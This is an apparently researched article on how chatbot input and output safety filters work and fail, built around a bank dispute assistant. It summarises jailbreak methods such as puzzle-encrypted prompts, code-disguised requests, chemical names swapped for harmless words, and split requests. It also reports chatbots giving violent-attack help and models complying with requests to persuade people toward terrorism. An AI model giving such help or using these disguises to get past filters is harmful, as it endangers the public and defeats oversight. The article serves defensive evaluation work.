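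In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the hidden text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. So for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt without also blocking harmless ones. Two further theorems extend this result to any filter that runs in a feasible time, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

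Someone would have to deliberately build a model to search for hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived. But they argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network. This is a reason not to treat a prompt filter as a guarantee, but it is not evidence that any deployed assistant has the weakness, and the theorems don't estimate how many attacks a real filter misses.

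Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters, including ones more powerful than the model, but the result concerns answers whose harm is hidden behind a puzzle. They say that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. A plain list of the disputes that a bank pays without investigating is closer to this case, even if the customer cleverly disguised the request for it.

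A company can narrow the gap by using a larger filter or by blocking messages that the filter cannot read. A bank could block such messages with little disruption, since few of its customers write in code. But a general chatbot that did so would lose many legitimate uses, such as help with programming and translation.

### Some harmful requests need no disguise

Methods that look for signs of a jailbreak don't help when the assistant answers a harmful request that doesn't use one. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. The testers presented themselves as interested in committing violence, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously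 Helpful*.

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Perplexity, a search assistant, helped every time, and Meta AI helped 97% of the time. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude mostly refused, and Claude discouraged the violence in 76% of its responses.

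ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. OpenAI called the test's methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to refuse such requests more often. Google replied that the test had used an older Gemini model, and Meta said it had fixed the problem. Gizmodo judged the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour.

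Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as help. One example of assistance was a campus map, which is harmless to most people who ask for one but became a problem because of what the user had said about violence. A filter that checked the whole conversation could have detected this, so the test shows a failure of the safeguards in use at the time, not a limit on what input filters can do. The refusals by Claude and My AI support the same conclusion.

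Later figures suggest that the problem persisted. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), a press release published by Newsroom America and apparently from the same campaign group, covers tests in which researchers posed as children and raised subjects such as self-harm. By the group's count, 41% of ChatGPT's responses were harmful even when the researchers didn't try to get around the safeguards. Simple bypass techniques raised the share to 82%.

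FAR.AI found a similar gap when it asked models to persuade other people to do harm. Its test, described in *It's the Thought that Counts*, asks one model to persuade a simulated person over several messages. Another model judges whether it tried, regardless of whether the attempt would have worked. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models refuse virtually all direct requests for help with a crime. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to persuade someone else in favour of clearly harmful acts, including terrorism and violence. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied 35% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10%, so the behaviour is avoidable.

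Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% with little reasoning and about 25% with a lot, while the other two models stayed near zero either way. Kowal and colleagues say they used no jailbreak, but two sentences in their instructions presented the task as a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade 75% of the time.

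In the published examples, the harmful instruction was in the system prompt. The user's message was an ordinary objection that the idea was wrong, so it contained nothing that a filter checking only that message should have blocked.

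## What does checking the answer add?

The main argument for output filters is that a harmful answer is harder to disguise than a harmful prompt. A bank customer can present a question about false claims as research, fiction or computer code, but an answer that helps with a false claim has to contain the help, usually in a form the customer can find. An output filter can check for that content directly, while an input filter has to predict it from the prompt.

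Reading the answer also makes it less important to know whether the person asking is an honest customer or a fraudster. The assistant can explain to either one in general terms why disputes fail, but it shouldn't give either one a list of the disputes that the bank pays without investigating. When an answer is harmful only in light of the question, a company can use an exchange classifier, which reads the two together, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The argument is weakest when the user can get the content in a form that the filter doesn't recognise, such as a code.

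### A test with one forbidden word

A defence can fail because it has a poor definition of harm, or because it doesn't enforce the definition it has. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) studied enforcement alone in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They chose a definition that nobody could dispute: an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". They collected 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make, and tried to stop three small open models from using it.

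After further training, the models always avoided the word when asked ordinary questions. But when the researchers ran an automated search for disruptive strings of characters, the models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. The researchers then added three input defences: rewording the prompt, adding examples of refusals, and checking perplexity. Against attacks tailored to each defence, the models avoided the word between 0% and 37.5% of the time.

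Kim and colleagues suggest that attackers can always exploit the gap between what an input filter measures and what makes an answer unsafe. An output filter can avoid this gap by testing directly whether an answer meets the definition of unsafe. For example, if an answer is unsafe when it contains the word "purple", a program can search every answer for that word and withhold the ones that contain it.

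An output filter is only as good as its definition of harm. One benchmark counts an answer as toxic if Perspective API, an automated scorer, rates it above 0.5. Kim and colleagues used the same scorer to filter GPT-4's answers. The toxicity rate fell from 41% to zero, and GPT-4 did no worse on a reading comprehension test. The drop to zero was guaranteed, because the same program both filtered and scored the answers. When they used another benchmark's harm classifier as the filter, it rejected 64.3% of a model's answers to the reading comprehension questions.

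Some of a bank's secrets are nearly as easy to define as "purple". Software can compare an answer with other customers' account numbers or with the text of an internal rule, although catching a reworded rule would take a more flexible check. The bank has no such list for "advice that helps with a false claim", so it needs a classifier or a judge model, which will make mistakes.

### Scoring finished and unfinished answers

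The simplest output filter checks the answer after the model has finished writing it. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a version in which a second model receives the answer along with explicit safety criteria, and the user sees only answers it classifies as safe. Because the second model has the whole text, a refusal at the start need not mislead it.

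Most chat assistants, however, display words as the model writes them. A company that checks only finished answers must either keep the user waiting or show the text and withdraw it later, as Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference*. By then the user may have read the answer or saved a copy.

The alternative is to score the answer as the model writes it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system that Anthropic built this way. After each token, a classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

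sₜ = P(complete answer is harmful | x₁ … xₜ)

The system stops the answer as soon as sₜ exceeds a threshold θ. An answer therefore gets through only if its highest score, max(s₁, …, s_T), stays at or below θ. In training, each unfinished version of an answer has the same label as the finished one, so the classifier learns to predict the finished answer's label before the answer is complete.

To check answers as they are being written, companies can't simply reuse a classifier trained on finished ones. Li and colleagues trained one that wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless answers when it read them in full, but about 37% when it judged them token by token, probably because an unfinished passage can look worse than the whole and each new token is another chance for a false alarm. Their own monitor, which they trained on answers with the harmful words labelled, wrongly flagged about 2% and caught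 97% of the harmful answers. The test used stored answers, some from a model without refusals, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would work against someone trying to evade it.

The monitor stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens. As k increases from 1 to 10, the share of stopped answers that are harmful rises from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers the monitor catches falls from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for children's services and a larger one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people. That advice suits rude or off-topic answers better than leaks of account data.

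On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. The harmful answers in the dataset are about 415 words long, so a user would typically see around 75 words. That might be too little to explain a complicated crime, but it is more than enough to reveal another customer's address.

Sharma and colleagues measured how often harmful text would appear before the output filter stopped an answer. Their system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts seeking information on chemical weapons. They took the answers that only the output filter had blocked, cut each one at the token where the filter would have stopped it, and used another model to judge the remaining text. The model judged that text harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

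An answer filter's protection also depends on when the surrounding software stops showing text. During an earlier public test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, which made one participant appear to have found a universal jailbreak. A company can hold back text from before the flag as well by displaying it slightly behind the model's writing. If the display runs 50 tokens behind, the user never sees the last 50 tokens before a flag. This delay adds a short wait at the start of every answer.

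### Blocking, replacing or trying again

When the filter flags an answer, the company can end the reply, replace it with a stock message, have the model write another answer, or pass the request to a different model. A second try is better for an honest customer whose question got a badly worded reply, but it also gives a jailbreak another chance to work.

Suppose that a jailbreak makes the model write a harmful answer with probability q, and that the filter misses a harmful answer with probability m. If the company blocks flagged answers, the attack succeeds with probability qm. If the model instead keeps trying until an answer passes, and the filter passes every harmless answer, the probability is

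qm / (qm + 1 − q)

assuming that the tries are independent. With q = 0.9 and m = 0.2, blocking lets 18% of attacks succeed, and unlimited retries let 64% succeed. Even a single retry raises the figure to 31%. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* describes adding safety constraints to the second request, which should reduce q. Without such a change, a stock message is the safer choice.

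### Six filters against ten attacks

Xin and colleagues compared input and output checks. They merged five existing test sets and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 harmful requests in ten categories. Each request had a harmless counterpart on the same subject. The researchers selected ten attacks, including automated searches, fictional scenarios, requests disguised as code and gradual escalation. They tested these on five small open models and two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, but did not run every attack against every model.

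The six filters were:

- OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard, which classify harmful content.
- PromptGuard, also from Meta, and InjecGuard, which are trained to detect attack prompts.
- GradSafe, which analyses how a model's internal gradients respond to a prompt and so cannot check answers.
- o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which the researchers simply asked whether a text described harmful behaviour.

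Every filter except GradSafe judged both the prompt and the answer, even when it had already flagged the prompt. The study therefore reports an input detection rate, an output detection rate and a pass rate, which is the share of attempts that neither check flagged. The target models and attacks are too old for these rates to describe current assistants, but the detections and misses still help explain what a second check can add.

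The clearest case for output filters is CodeChameleon, an attack that scrambles a request and presents it as a programming task. In attacks on GPT-4-Turbo, Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 77% of the answers, and OpenAI's filter flagged 1% of the prompts and 53% of the answers. The disguise hid the requests from both filters better than it hid the answers.

Ordinary language can have the same effect. In one example, another model rewrote a harmful request as an assignment for a criminology course. OpenAI's filter passed the prompt but flagged GPT-4o's answer, a guide to human trafficking from the perpetrators' point of view.

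The output rates include failed attacks, and a filter should pass the harmless answers those attacks produce. When GPT-4-Turbo faced gradual escalation, Llama Guard flagged 96% of the prompts but only 14% of the answers. Much of that gap is because the attack succeeded only 32% of the time. But even if every flagged answer came from a successful attack, the filter would have missed more than half of the successes.

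The filter can also err by flagging too many answers. CodeChameleon succeeded against GPT-4-Turbo in 54% of attempts according to the study's judge, but Llama Guard flagged 77% of the answers. In at least 23% of attempts, the filter therefore flagged an answer that the judge did not count as a success. Some of these answers may have been partly harmful, and others may have been flagged by mistake.

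A few of the published rows cannot be right, because their pass rate is higher than the share of prompts that got past the input check. For PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewords the request, OpenAI's filter reportedly flagged 57% of the prompts to GPT-4-Turbo. At most 43% of the attempts could then pass, but the reported pass rate is 50%. Llama Guard's figures for another attack on GPT-4-Turbo have the same problem, as do PromptGuard's for PAIR on GPT-4o. The rows used here are arithmetically possible.

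### When both checks miss

Llama Guard's input check missed 61% of the CodeChameleon attempts against GPT-4-Turbo, and its output check missed 23%. If the two checks had failed independently, 14% of the attempts would have passed both (0.61 × 0.23). The actual figure was 21%, close to the worst possible result of 23%, in which every attempt missed by the output check is also missed by the input check.

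We can calculate from the same figures that the output check flagged about 95% of the answers to prompts that the input check had already flagged, but only about 66% of the answers to prompts that had got through. A company that relied on the overall rate of 77% would therefore overestimate how much the output check adds.

Failed attacks could explain part of this, since a prompt that looks harmless to the filter may also get a harmless answer. Attacks that almost always succeeded are a cleaner test. The table gives Llama Guard's results for three such attacks, all on Mistral-7B, and for CodeChameleon. TAP is similar to PAIR but tries several rewordings at once.

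| Attack and target | Success without a filter | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon, GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 39% | 77% | 21% | 14% |
| CodeChameleon, GPT-4o | 71% | 39% | 85% | 13% | 9% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral-7B | 98% | 67% | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% | 3% |
| TAP, Mistral-7B | 98% | 87% | 69% | 8% | 4% |

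In all five rows, more attempts got past both checks than would be expected if the checks missed attempts independently. For the three attacks on Mistral-7B, the number was at least twice what was expected. Where attacks mostly failed, the pattern sometimes reversed. For example, AutoDAN succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B only 6% of the time, and 28% of its attempts passed both checks, compared with an expected 33%. But most of those answers were harmless, so they are weak evidence of how often both checks miss harmful ones.

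The TAP row also counts against a simple version of the visibility argument. Nearly every answer was harmful, yet Llama Guard flagged fewer answers than prompts. At least 29% of the attempts produced a harmful answer that the output check missed.

One likely reason that both checks miss the same attempts is that they use the same definition of harm. Two of the attempts that passed both of OpenAI's checks asked GPT-4o for articles calling the September 11 attacks a hoax and linking 5G to COVID-19. The main categories of OpenAI's filter include hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. A filter that doesn't treat conspiracy theories as harmful will pass the answer as readily as the request. In such cases, a company would gain more from improving the definition than from checking the answer against the same one.

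*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller benefit from the second check. It used only jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, a small model from 2023, so the test excluded attacks that had failed on that model. OpenAI's filter missed 56.2% of the prompts, and its output check then caught 3.1% of those. Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% of the prompts and then caught 13.7% of those. The paper's own system, which compares prompts and answers with a growing collection of known jailbreaks, missed 13.7% and then caught 15.9% of those.

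These results could mean that the two checks have the same blind spots, or that the output checks are weak in general. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often each output check flags answers to prompts that the input check caught. A separate system that checks only answers, using several models in different roles, caught 47.3% of the full set of jailbreaks, which shows that many of the answers were detectable.

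Sharma and colleagues found a much larger benefit from their second check. They ran a sample of prompts that people had written to break Anthropic's system against different combinations of safeguards. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without refusals.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
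| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

The input filter accounted for most of the reduction, but the output filter stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks. Sharma and colleagues had trained their two classifiers for different jobs. They also trained the input classifier to block attempts to get around the output classifier by setting up a code or making the answer unintelligible without the prompt. OpenAI's filter and Llama Guard, by contrast, are general tools for classifying harmful content.

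The test didn't include the output filter on its own, so it can't establish which filter is better. The filters were also a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, which is too strict for a commercial assistant. The attacks' success rate without filters was low, probably because many of the people who wrote them had changed their questions to get past the safeguards.

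### A strong check on the prompt

The strongest evidence against relying on output filters is o3's performance as a prompt filter. In Xin and colleagues' tests on GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, o3 flagged between 93% and 100% of the prompts, depending on the attack. Llama Guard caught 39% of the CodeChameleon prompts to GPT-4-Turbo, but o3 caught 97%, leaving at most 3% for an output check to stop. This fits the earlier argument that disguises work best when the filter is much less capable than the assistant. If a company can afford a powerful judge for every prompt, an output filter may add little, at least against attacks not designed to fool the judge.

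But o3 also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, compared with 6% for Llama Guard and 5% for OpenAI's filter. PromptGuard flagged nearly every attack on the two OpenAI models, but also every harmless prompt. Xin and colleagues emphasise that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack they tried. That finding means little if the filter is PromptGuard, because a filter that flags everything would also detect every attack.

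The harmless prompts were unusually difficult, including questions about the history of bomb technology and how the Columbine school shooters planned their attack. So o3's 14% is not an estimate for everyday conversation, but it is more relevant to a bank assistant that often discusses fraud with honest customers.

These false-positive rates apply to prompts, so they are not enough to decide whether a company should add an output filter or make its input filter stricter. To compare the two options fairly, researchers would adjust both systems until they blocked the same share of harmless conversations, then count the harmful answers that reached users under each.

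### Where an output filter still helps

An output filter can catch some harmful answers, so a company that adds one can relax its input filter and let more doubtful questions through. Adding the output filter without relaxing the input filter does not reduce false alarms, because the system blocks a conversation if either filter flags it. With a looser input filter, the bank's assistant could explain why disputes fail, and the output filter would block the explanation only if it turned into advice on making a false claim.

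An output filter also helps when the harmful instruction is in the system prompt, as in the Gemini 3 Pro tests, or in a web page, rather than in the user's message. The filter checks the answer, which is the text that could do harm, wherever the instruction came from.

New disguises should also affect an output filter less than an input filter. In tests, Sharma and colleagues' output classifiers performed better on disguises that had not appeared in the training data than on familiar ones. The researchers give two likely reasons. A disguise can be new to the input classifier while the answer it produces resembles answers the output classifier has already learned to recognise. Some new disguises also damaged the model's answers, which made them look more suspicious, though this effect may fade as models become more capable.

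Finally, an output filter can help improve the input filter by supplying examples. When the output check in Chang and colleagues' system catches a jailbreak that the input check missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection. The collection started empty, and the input check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. The method worked best on attacks that reuse a fixed template and much less well on PAIR and TAP, whose wording varies more. It cannot learn from a jailbreak that both checks miss.

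## Why do output filters miss harmful answers?

An output filter can miss a harmful answer because the answer means little without the question, comes in a form the filter handles badly, or contains something the filter's rules don't prohibit. It can also detect the harm too late, after the user has read the text or a tool has acted.

### Answers that look harmless on their own

Suppose a bank customer asks whether the bank pays disputes below a certain amount without investigating, and the assistant replies "Yes". The reply reveals an internal criterion, but a filter that receives only the word "Yes" cannot detect the disclosure.

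Attackers can create the same problem deliberately. Sharma and colleagues described an Anthropic system whose output filter judged answers without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that people got past this design by having the model disguise what it wrote. Some had it replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless ones, so that reagents became "food flavorings", and others used metaphors or riddles. The prompt explains the substitution, so without it the answer looks like an odd but harmless recipe. Attackers also got past the input filter by splitting a request into pieces, scattering them through a longer text such as computer code, and having the model reassemble them.

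Two attacks that combined a scattered request with a disguised answer cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the score less. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so the effect of such disguises on the score is unknown.

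Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, as an input filter would. Then, as the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far. To compare the two designs, testers looked for attacks that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

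| | Separate input and output filters | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Relative computing cost of the filters | 1 | 1.5 |

Anthropic says the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half, but two vulnerabilities are too few to be sure of that. If the systems were equally weak and every attempt had the same chance of exposing a vulnerability, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. A later version that needed less compute had almost the same rate over 569,000 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely. Some of that improvement may come from size, though, because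 the exchange classifier was larger than the output filter it replaced.

A deployer can also accidentally omit the context by sending the filter only the answer. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that Llama Guard 4, the company's current filter, should receive the user's message whenever it judges an answer.

Giving the filter the conversation exposes it to text that the attacker wrote. Meta warns in its model card, in the copy hosted by NVIDIA, that prompt injection could bypass the filter or change how it works. If an assistant remembers earlier chats, a user can also set up a code in one conversation and use it in another, where the filter doesn't receive the key.

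### Languages, codes and other forms

Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on answers in English and seven other languages, including French, Hindi and Thai. According to the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the filter caught 69% of harmful answers in English but only 43% on average in the other languages. It wrongly flagged 11% of harmless answers in English and 3% in the others. Part of the gap may therefore come from the filter flagging fewer answers of any kind in those languages, and a lower threshold could catch some of the harmful answers it missed.

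A lower threshold doesn't help if the filter can't distinguish harmful text from harmless text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested how well five open moderation systems ranked hateful messages above harmless ones with similar wording, a measure that doesn't depend on any threshold. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system fell short of native speakers. More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages, but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. The test used hateful messages, so it doesn't show how often a filter would miss advice on fraud in those languages.

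English isn't always the safest language either. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that were easier to jailbreak in English than in languages with little training text. Those results concern the models' own refusals, but they are a good reason for a bank to test its filter in every language it supports.

Filters can miss harmful text written in unusual characters. In one experiment in *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), harmful prompts used an altered form of ordinary letters. Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100, and WildGuard, another open filter, blocked none. Both filters also judge answers, so they could miss harmful answers written this way too.

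The closest measurement for code concerns tool calls, the messages an assistant sends to other software. *ToolRosetta* (2026) tested filters on the same calls written in JSON, a standard data format, and as code. The results of four specialised filters changed by 21 to 47 percentage points, while those of a fifth stayed the same. A forty-line program that converted the code back into JSON restored the original verdicts exactly.

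A company can apply the same idea to answers by translating them, undoing encodings and removing formatting before the filter judges them. This works only when the conversion is possible. The program in *ToolRosetta* can't handle arbitrary code or calls described in prose, and a translation can lose the detail that made an answer harmful. A simpler option for a bank is to let its assistant answer only in the languages and formats in which it has tested the filter.

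### Harms missing from the filter's list

Some harmful answers are in plain English and still get through because they fall outside the filter's categories. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, which are quite different from the ones a bank would list: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, weapons of mass destruction, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections, and abuse of code interpreters (tools that run code for the model).

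| What the bank must keep out of an answer | Closest Llama Guard 4 category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| How to get a false dispute accepted | Non-violent crimes | Good, as the description names fraud |
| Another customer's payments | Privacy | Partial, as the text may not reveal whose account it is |
| Which disputes the bank pays without investigating | None | Intellectual property covers only other parties' rights |
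| A promise of a refund that the bank's rules forbid | None | None |
| A wrong explanation of a customer's right to dispute a charge | Specialised advice | Poor, as the category covers giving advice, not getting it wrong |

The case in the last row can be costly. Leal points out in an article on banking chatbots that regulators treat misleading a borrower about dispute rights as a compliance failure. The categories can also be too strict for a bank, because the one for specialised advice prohibits specialised financial advice, which a bank may want its assistant to give.

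In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Bloomberg researchers Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) listed risks for investment firms, including leaks of confidential information, market abuse and off-topic answers. People then attacked several financial question-answering systems, and annotators labelled 772 of the 7,340 answers unsafe. Llama Guard 3 caught 12% of the unsafe answers.

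Gehrmann and colleagues added the missing categories to the filters' instructions, which Meta's format allows, but the filters still missed most unsafe answers. Llama Guard 3's detection rate rose only to 13%, while the share of ordinary business questions it wrongly flagged rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. The detection rate of Google's ShieldGemma rose from 2% to 25%, but it then flagged a third of the ordinary questions. The researchers suggest that training on a fixed list of categories leaves these filters unable to adapt to a new list. The test may be a little harsh, since about half of the unsafe answers were labeled as jailbreaking, which describes how someone obtained an answer rather than what it contains.

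Choosing a different filter can help more than editing the categories. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on requests, statements and conversations based on official rules. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the finance violations, one of OpenAI's moderation services caught 9%, Llama Guard 4 caught 61%, and IBM's small Granite Guardian 3B caught 86%.

Even 61% is too flattering. Kang and colleagues also report each filter's F1 score, which falls when a filter misses violations or raises false alarms. If half of the examples are harmless, the false-positive rate follows from the F1 score and the share of violations caught (R):

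false-positive rate = 2R / F1 − 1 − R

The researchers made harmless counterparts for the harmful examples, so it is reasonable to assume an even split between the two. On that assumption, Llama Guard 4's F1 score of 0.585 implies that it wrongly flagged about 47% of the harmless finance examples, which is not much better than guessing. Granite Guardian's score of 0.904 implies about 4%. But a filter that covers general financial rules still doesn't cover the rules of a particular bank.

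### Filters that read a written policy

Another kind of filter applies a policy written by the deployer. OpenAI released an open one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes in October 2025. The deployer puts the policy in the system message and the text to judge in the user message. The model reasons through the policy and returns a verdict, with a rule number and a short explanation if asked. OpenAI recommends this approach for subtle subjects where the developer has too few examples to train a classifier and can accept a slower check.

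OpenAI's own results are mixed. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave the filter several policies at once and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right for every policy. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, about the same as the far bigger GPT-5 with reasoning. With a single short policy, on a public set of chatbot queries, the larger version had an F1 score of 79.3%. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

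An outside test found that one filter often failed to identify exactly which rules a conversation broke. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,000 conversations in ten subjects, including fraud, with matching policies. The filter had to name every rule that a conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules per policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard named exactly the right set 38.6% of the time. Its score fell to 2.0% when the researchers added exceptions and conditions, which brought the average to about 29 rules.

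Exact match is a strict standard. A filter that judged each of 16 rules correctly 94.2% of the time, independently, would get all 16 right only about 38% of the time (0.942¹⁶ ≈ 0.38). A bank may need to find just one broken rule to block an answer. But strict scoring does not fully explain the fall to 2.0%. Of the rules that either the filter or the answer key marked as broken, the two disagreed on 18% when there were no exceptions and 52% when there were.

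Asking about one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already attached, largely solved this problem. Exact-match scores were 46.5% without exceptions and 42.3% with them. This method requires a separate check for every rule, and somebody has to work out beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the policies around invented concepts, even this method scored only 8.0%. A bank should therefore write its policies in ordinary words rather than invented terms.

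### A short policy for disputed payments

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't allowed, and four to six labelled examples near the boundary. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens, no vague words such as "usually", and a route to human review for unclear cases. For the bank's disputes, the instructions and definitions could be:

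- Judge the assistant's last answer in light of the whole conversation. Return 0 if it breaks no rule, or 1 and the rule number if it does.
- If the conversation leaves the matter unclear, send the answer to a member of staff.
- A false dispute is one in which the customer knows that the payment was valid. An internal criterion is any unpublished amount, score or list that the bank uses to decide disputes.
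- A refusal or warning at the start does not excuse what follows it.
- If an answer breaks several rules, return the lowest number.

The criteria and examples come in pairs on the same subject.

| Rule | Prohibited answer | Permitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No help with false disputes | Suggests what to claim after the customer has said that the parcel arrived | Lists the evidence to send if a parcel never arrived |
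| 2. No internal criteria | Gives an amount below which the bank pays without investigating | Explains the published steps and how long they take |
| 3. No details of other customers | Lists payments from someone else's account | Lists payments from the customer's own account |
| 4. No promised outcomes | Guarantees a refund before anyone has reviewed the dispute | Explains when a refund is possible and how to appeal |

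In the earlier conversation about disputes, honest answers to the first four questions break none of these rules. A substantive answer to the fifth question, about which disputes the bank accepts without investigating, breaks rule 2. A substantive answer to the sixth, about how to get a false dispute accepted, breaks rule 1.

The filter can't check some of the rules from the answer alone. Rule 1 depends on what the customer said earlier, so the filter has to receive the conversation. For rule 3, the bank's software has to send the filter the account the customer is logged in to. The policy doesn't need to include the real criteria, because the filter can treat any specific unpublished amount as a violation, so a leaked policy wouldn't reveal them.

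### Testing the filter on pairs

To test the policy, the bank needs many more pairs than the few it uses as examples. Staff who handle disputes should label them, and the two answers in each pair should have similar wording and length so that the filter can't succeed by reacting to words such as "fraud". A common error in *SafePyramid* was matching keywords regardless of who made a claim or whether the text denied it. A filter that makes this error could wrongly flag an answer that warns customers against a false claim.

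The bank should count a pair as passed only if the filter blocks the prohibited answer and allows the permitted one:

pair score = pairs with both verdicts correct / all pairs

A filter that blocks everything catches every prohibited answer but gets a pair score of zero. One that flags answers at random with probability p scores p(1 − p) on average, which is never more than 25%. Pai and Xian took a similar precaution in their test of banking assistants. They matched fraudsters with legitimate customers and included a baseline that always refuses or passes the case to staff, because that baseline would look excellent if they counted only the fraud it stopped.

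Next, the bank can test the filter on the same prohibited answers in other forms: in each supported language, as a table, after a polite refusal, and without the preceding conversation. If the score drops for only one version, the bank knows which weakness to fix. It should also repeat the test, since a filter that reasons can give different verdicts on the same text. Passing 100 out of 100 pairs is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a filter that fails on 3% of pairs would pass 100 in a row about 5% of the time.

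Prohibited answers for a test set can be difficult to write. Pai and Xian avoided using heavily safety-trained models such as Claude Fable 5 to play their fraudsters because such models often declined the role. A bank that asks a model to write its test answers may have the same problem. Its staff should also use invented amounts and criteria, because real ones could also leak from the test set.

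### An opening refusal

The bank's policy mentions opening refusals because of the "refusal but engagement" pattern that Leal found. A filter could miss such answers if it learned from its training examples to treat an opening refusal as a sign of a harmless answer. Answers that open with a refusal usually are harmless, so this shortcut would rarely cause errors in training.

One remedy is to judge the answer a second time with the opening sentences removed. This works if the refusal and the substance are separate, but it can also remove context that makes the rest acceptable. "We can't advise on that, but here is how to report a suspicious payment" is a good reply, but a filter that treated any text after a refusal as a violation would block it. The pairs of answers for this test should therefore all begin with the same refusal and differ only in what follows.

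### Pieces from separate conversations

Mosaic prompts, which split a task among several chats, can defeat an output filter too, because each part of the answer may be harmless by any reasonable policy. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that output filters assume harm will be visible in a single prompt or response, but an AI agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. Tests of single answers can't measure that kind of harm. The tests described in UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, which are built around three complex crime scenarios, come closer to measuring it.

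A bank can connect the pieces of a harmful answer more easily than a public chatbot can, because its customers log in with a verified identity and can't easily open ten accounts. It could keep a record of each customer's near misses and consider them when checking a new answer. For example, an answer about evidence for missing parcels might deserve a closer look if the same customer had asked the day before about claims that nobody investigates. But the record raises privacy questions, and it doesn't help when several people each ask for one piece.

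### Text that appears before the verdict

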